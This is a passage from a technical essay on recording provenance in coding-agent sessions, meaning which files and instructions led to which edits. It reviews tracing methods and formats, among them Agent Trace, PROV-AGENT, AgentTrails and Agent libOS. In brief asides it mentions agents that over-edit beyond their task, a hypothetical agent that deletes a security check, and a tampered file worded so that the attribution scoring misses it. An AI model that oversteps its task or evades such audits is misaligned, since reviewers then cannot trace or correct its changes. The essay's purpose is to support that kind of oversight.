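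Wang and colleagues have a similar grade, the "candidate" link, for evidence that may have contributed content to a claim when no support is recorded. A candidate link requires a path along which content could have flowed. A possible link, as used here, requires only that the source was in the prompt, so it also covers rules like the one in `AGENTS.md`.

### Undoing damage and explaining a line

If the README turns out to be wrong, an undo search starts there and collects the writes with a known or estimated derivation edge to it, then the writes derived from those, and so on. In the example session, this search finds nothing because the README has no derivation edge. The commit message "Connect on port 8443 instead of 8080" may still have taken its port number from the README, so the search also has to follow the possible links, from the README to every call that used it and then to everything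 those calls wrote.

In a long session, this second pass returns every write made while the file was in the context, the same list that conservative merge would give. The grades help by putting that list in order. In the session with 40 reads followed by 25 writes, the cut-off at a 1% miss rate left 444 estimated edges, or about 11 writes for each file read. The other 14 writes are graded possible. The estimated edges omit about 0.75 true edges out of the session's 75, so a search that stopped at them would miss a damaged write for about one file in 50.

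That risk may be acceptable for an outdated README, but not for a file that an attacker has tampered with. The one-in-50 figure no longer holds for such a file, because the attacker may have worded it to score low. A reviewer can work through the estimated writes first and then run quicker checks on the rest, such as searching for the wrong value or rerunning the tests. When a reviewer clears a write, the search can drop whatever it reached only through that write, which often shortens the list considerably.

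Derivation in PROV isn't transitive, so the search program should report its findings as a list of writes to check instead of storing them as new derivations.

A reviewer who asks why `client.py` contains `connect(HOST, PORT)` should see only the known and estimated edges that concern that line. In the example, the edge from the test log covers the replaced line, but the edge from `config.py` covers the import line, where the model first chose the name. To include `config.py`, the program has to trace the name from its use back to its import, which an ordinary code analyser can do. The request has an edge to the whole tool call, so it belongs in a separate explanation of why the agent made the edit at all.

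Replaying the call without a source is a better way to choose the strong edges than raising the cut-off, which in the example would first remove `AGENTS.md`, the part of the explanation that a reviewer is least likely to guess. The replay can go into its own bundle, with counts of matching edits instead of a score. The explanation then shows the edges that a replay has confirmed and marks those without a replay as estimated.

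### From a finished line back to the write

A reviewer starts from the finished file, in which later edits have overwritten parts of earlier ones. If the agent adds a time limit on call 9, so that the line reads `connect(HOST, PORT, timeout=5)`, the edges from call 6 explain only part of that line.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, needed to match finished code to the steps that wrote it. They wanted to know whether agents change more code than a task requires, and at which point in a session the surplus enters. Their data were 7,660 successful sessions in which 18 models worked through GitHub's Copilot CLI agent. They traced the code as follows:

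1. Take the original files and apply the agent's recorded edits in order.
2. After each edit, note which step last wrote each line and which step deleted each original line that has gone.
3. Compare the result with the patch that the agent submitted, and discard the session if they differ.
4. Divide the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, and assign each block to the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines.

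On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, 96.7% of the sessions replayed exactly. DeepSWE, with 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, was harder. Goel and colleagues could not trace at least one block in 33.4% of its patches, and these untraced blocks made up 14.9% of all blocks.

Shell commands cause much of the difficulty. When an agent rewrites a file with a command such as `sed`, the log records the command but not the resulting text. Goel and colleagues assign such a file to the last command that writes and names it, and reconstruct its contents at that point by undoing the later edits. When the reconstruction fails, the file has no provenance. A harness can avoid the problem by saving the files before and after every command and comparing them.

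Assigning each block to its latest step suited their question, but it loses information that a derivation record needs. In the example, it would assign the whole line to call 9, whose sources may explain the time limit but not the name `PORT`. Comparing versions 2 and 3 of the file word by word shows that only `timeout=5` is new, so the rest of the line can keep its edges from call 6 without any estimate from a model. If call 9 had rewritten the line in full, the analyst would have to determine whether the model copied `PORT` from its own earlier edit or took it from `config.py` again.

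The replay also covers deletions. If the agent had removed a security check, the finished file would contain no line to trace, but step 2 would still identify the call that removed it.

### Formats that tie lines to conversations

Several published formats record part of this path as the agent works. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the company behind the Cursor code editor, links ranges of lines to the conversation that produced them. For each range, a record can give the first and last line, the conversation's web address, the model's identifier and a hash of the text. The record also labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown.

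To look up a line, a program runs the version-control system's blame command, which finds the revision that last changed the line. It then opens the Agent Trace record for that revision and finds the range containing the line. The record's line numbers refer to the file at that revision. The hash lets a program find the text again if someone moves it.

*Agent Trace* (2026), an entry in the technology review of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, rates the format as worth assessing. It notes that git's blame command can't tell human changes from AI ones. The open-source tool agentdiff, which works with several coding agents, writes and signs a similar record for each commit, with the agent's name, the model, the line ranges and an excerpt of the prompt.

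These formats trace a write only as far as the conversation. For the line in `client.py`, Agent Trace would point a reviewer to the whole session, and the reviewer would still have to work out that the name came from `config.py`. A derivation record would supply that source. Linking the two records takes an identifier for the single call that made the write. The Agent Trace specification doesn't require one, but its optional links to related items could hold it.

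Cursor leaves open where to store line-level records and what to do when a developer rebases, which rewrites the history that the revision numbers refer to. The specification's example also contains a "confidence" of 0.95 without defining it, so a reader can't tell whether the number refers to the model, the line range or something else.

### What current provenance systems claim

Systems that build graphs of agent runs differ in what their links mean, even when they use the same names for them.

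*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C provenance model to scientific workflows. It records each language-model call as using a prompt and a model and generating a response, and links each tool run to the calls behind it with the relation "was informed by". A wrapper around the language model's interface saves every prompt and response, along with settings such as temperature. The paper's example is a metal 3D-printing system under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which a language model uses scores, earlier decisions and user guidance to choose the control settings for each layer.

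Souza and colleagues want to use such a graph to find which input data led an agent to a particular decision, but the links they describe lead to the prompt as a whole. Because each layer's decision informs the next, tracing a bad decision at layer 500 would lead back through all 499 earlier ones without showing which mattered. The saved prompts are still what an attribution method needs, so a tool could add derivation edges to these records later.

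*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) works from finished logs without adding anything to the agent. Its program collects identifying strings from each tool's response, such as file names, paths, web addresses and storage identifiers. If a later call's arguments contain one of those strings, the program links the call to the earlier result. It stores weaker matches, such as shared values or search terms, as candidates. A language model then proposes changes to the draft graph, and the program accepts only those that refer to existing items and respect the order of events. Exact links, candidates and the model's changes stay distinguishable, much like the grades above.

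In the example session, the exact rule would probably link the test log to the edit, because both contain the name `client.py`. `PORT` would make `config.py` a candidate. The rule in `AGENTS.md` shares no identifier with the edit, so only the language model could suggest that link. Wu and colleagues have annotated 10 logs by hand and found 234 true links, but have not yet published accuracy figures.

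A "used" link in AgentTrails requires evidence that the call took something from the source. In the harness log above, `used` means only that the source was in the prompt or that a tool read it. Anyone who merges the two kinds of record has to rename one of the links. Otherwise, a missing "used" link in AgentTrails will look like proof that a file was not in the context.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) takes the most cautious position. It describes a runtime that controls what an agent may do and where its data may go, and that links model calls, tool calls, permissions and outside effects in one graph. Zhang describes these links as structural relations among the runtime's records and "makes no such semantic-causation claim". The runtime also keeps every security label on a model's output, even if the model seems to have ignored the labelled input. It therefore records known and possible links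 but doesn't estimate any. Even a graph with every required link doesn't explain an edit, because it could still treat the changelog and `config.py` alike.

### What has to be saved at the time

An analyst can add derivation edges months later, but only if the harness saved the right material during the session:

- the exact prompt of every call, including the standing instructions and tool descriptions, with the position where each source begins and ends
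- the model's full output, including any reasoning that the provider returns
- the model's version, its settings and the harness's version
- each file's contents before and after every edit and shell command
- the summary and the prompt that produced it, each time the harness compacts the context

Each prompt repeats the one before it, so the harness can save every prompt by storing each message and tool result once and keeping an ordered list of them for each call. In a session with 65 calls and a context that grows steadily to 200,000 tokens, this takes about 200,000 tokens plus the lists, while separate copies would take about 6.5 million.

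The lists should also cover what the model did not see. For each model call, Agent libOS records which stored items it included or left out and why. An item might be left out because it exceeded the token budget or the agent lacked permission. Agent libOS also records whether each included item appeared word for word, compacted or truncated. With such a list, an analyst could tell whether the rule in `AGENTS.md` was still in the context when the agent typed a port number inline.

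Full prompts may contain passwords, customer data and private code, so an organisation may not want to keep them. Zhang's runtime can reduce old records of model calls in stages, from the full text to a summary and then to a hash. A hash lets someone check that a given text is the one the model received, but no one can rerun a model on it. Any attribution therefore has to happen before the reduction, and nobody can later test an old edge with a newer method.

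Some evidence, such as a unique code planted in each tool result, exists only if the harness adds it while the agent runs. A provider can measure attention later if it keeps the prompt and the model's weights. Customers of a hosted model can replay calls only until the provider withdraws that version. After that, they can still score the saved text with an open model, and the provenance edge should name that model as the source of the scores.
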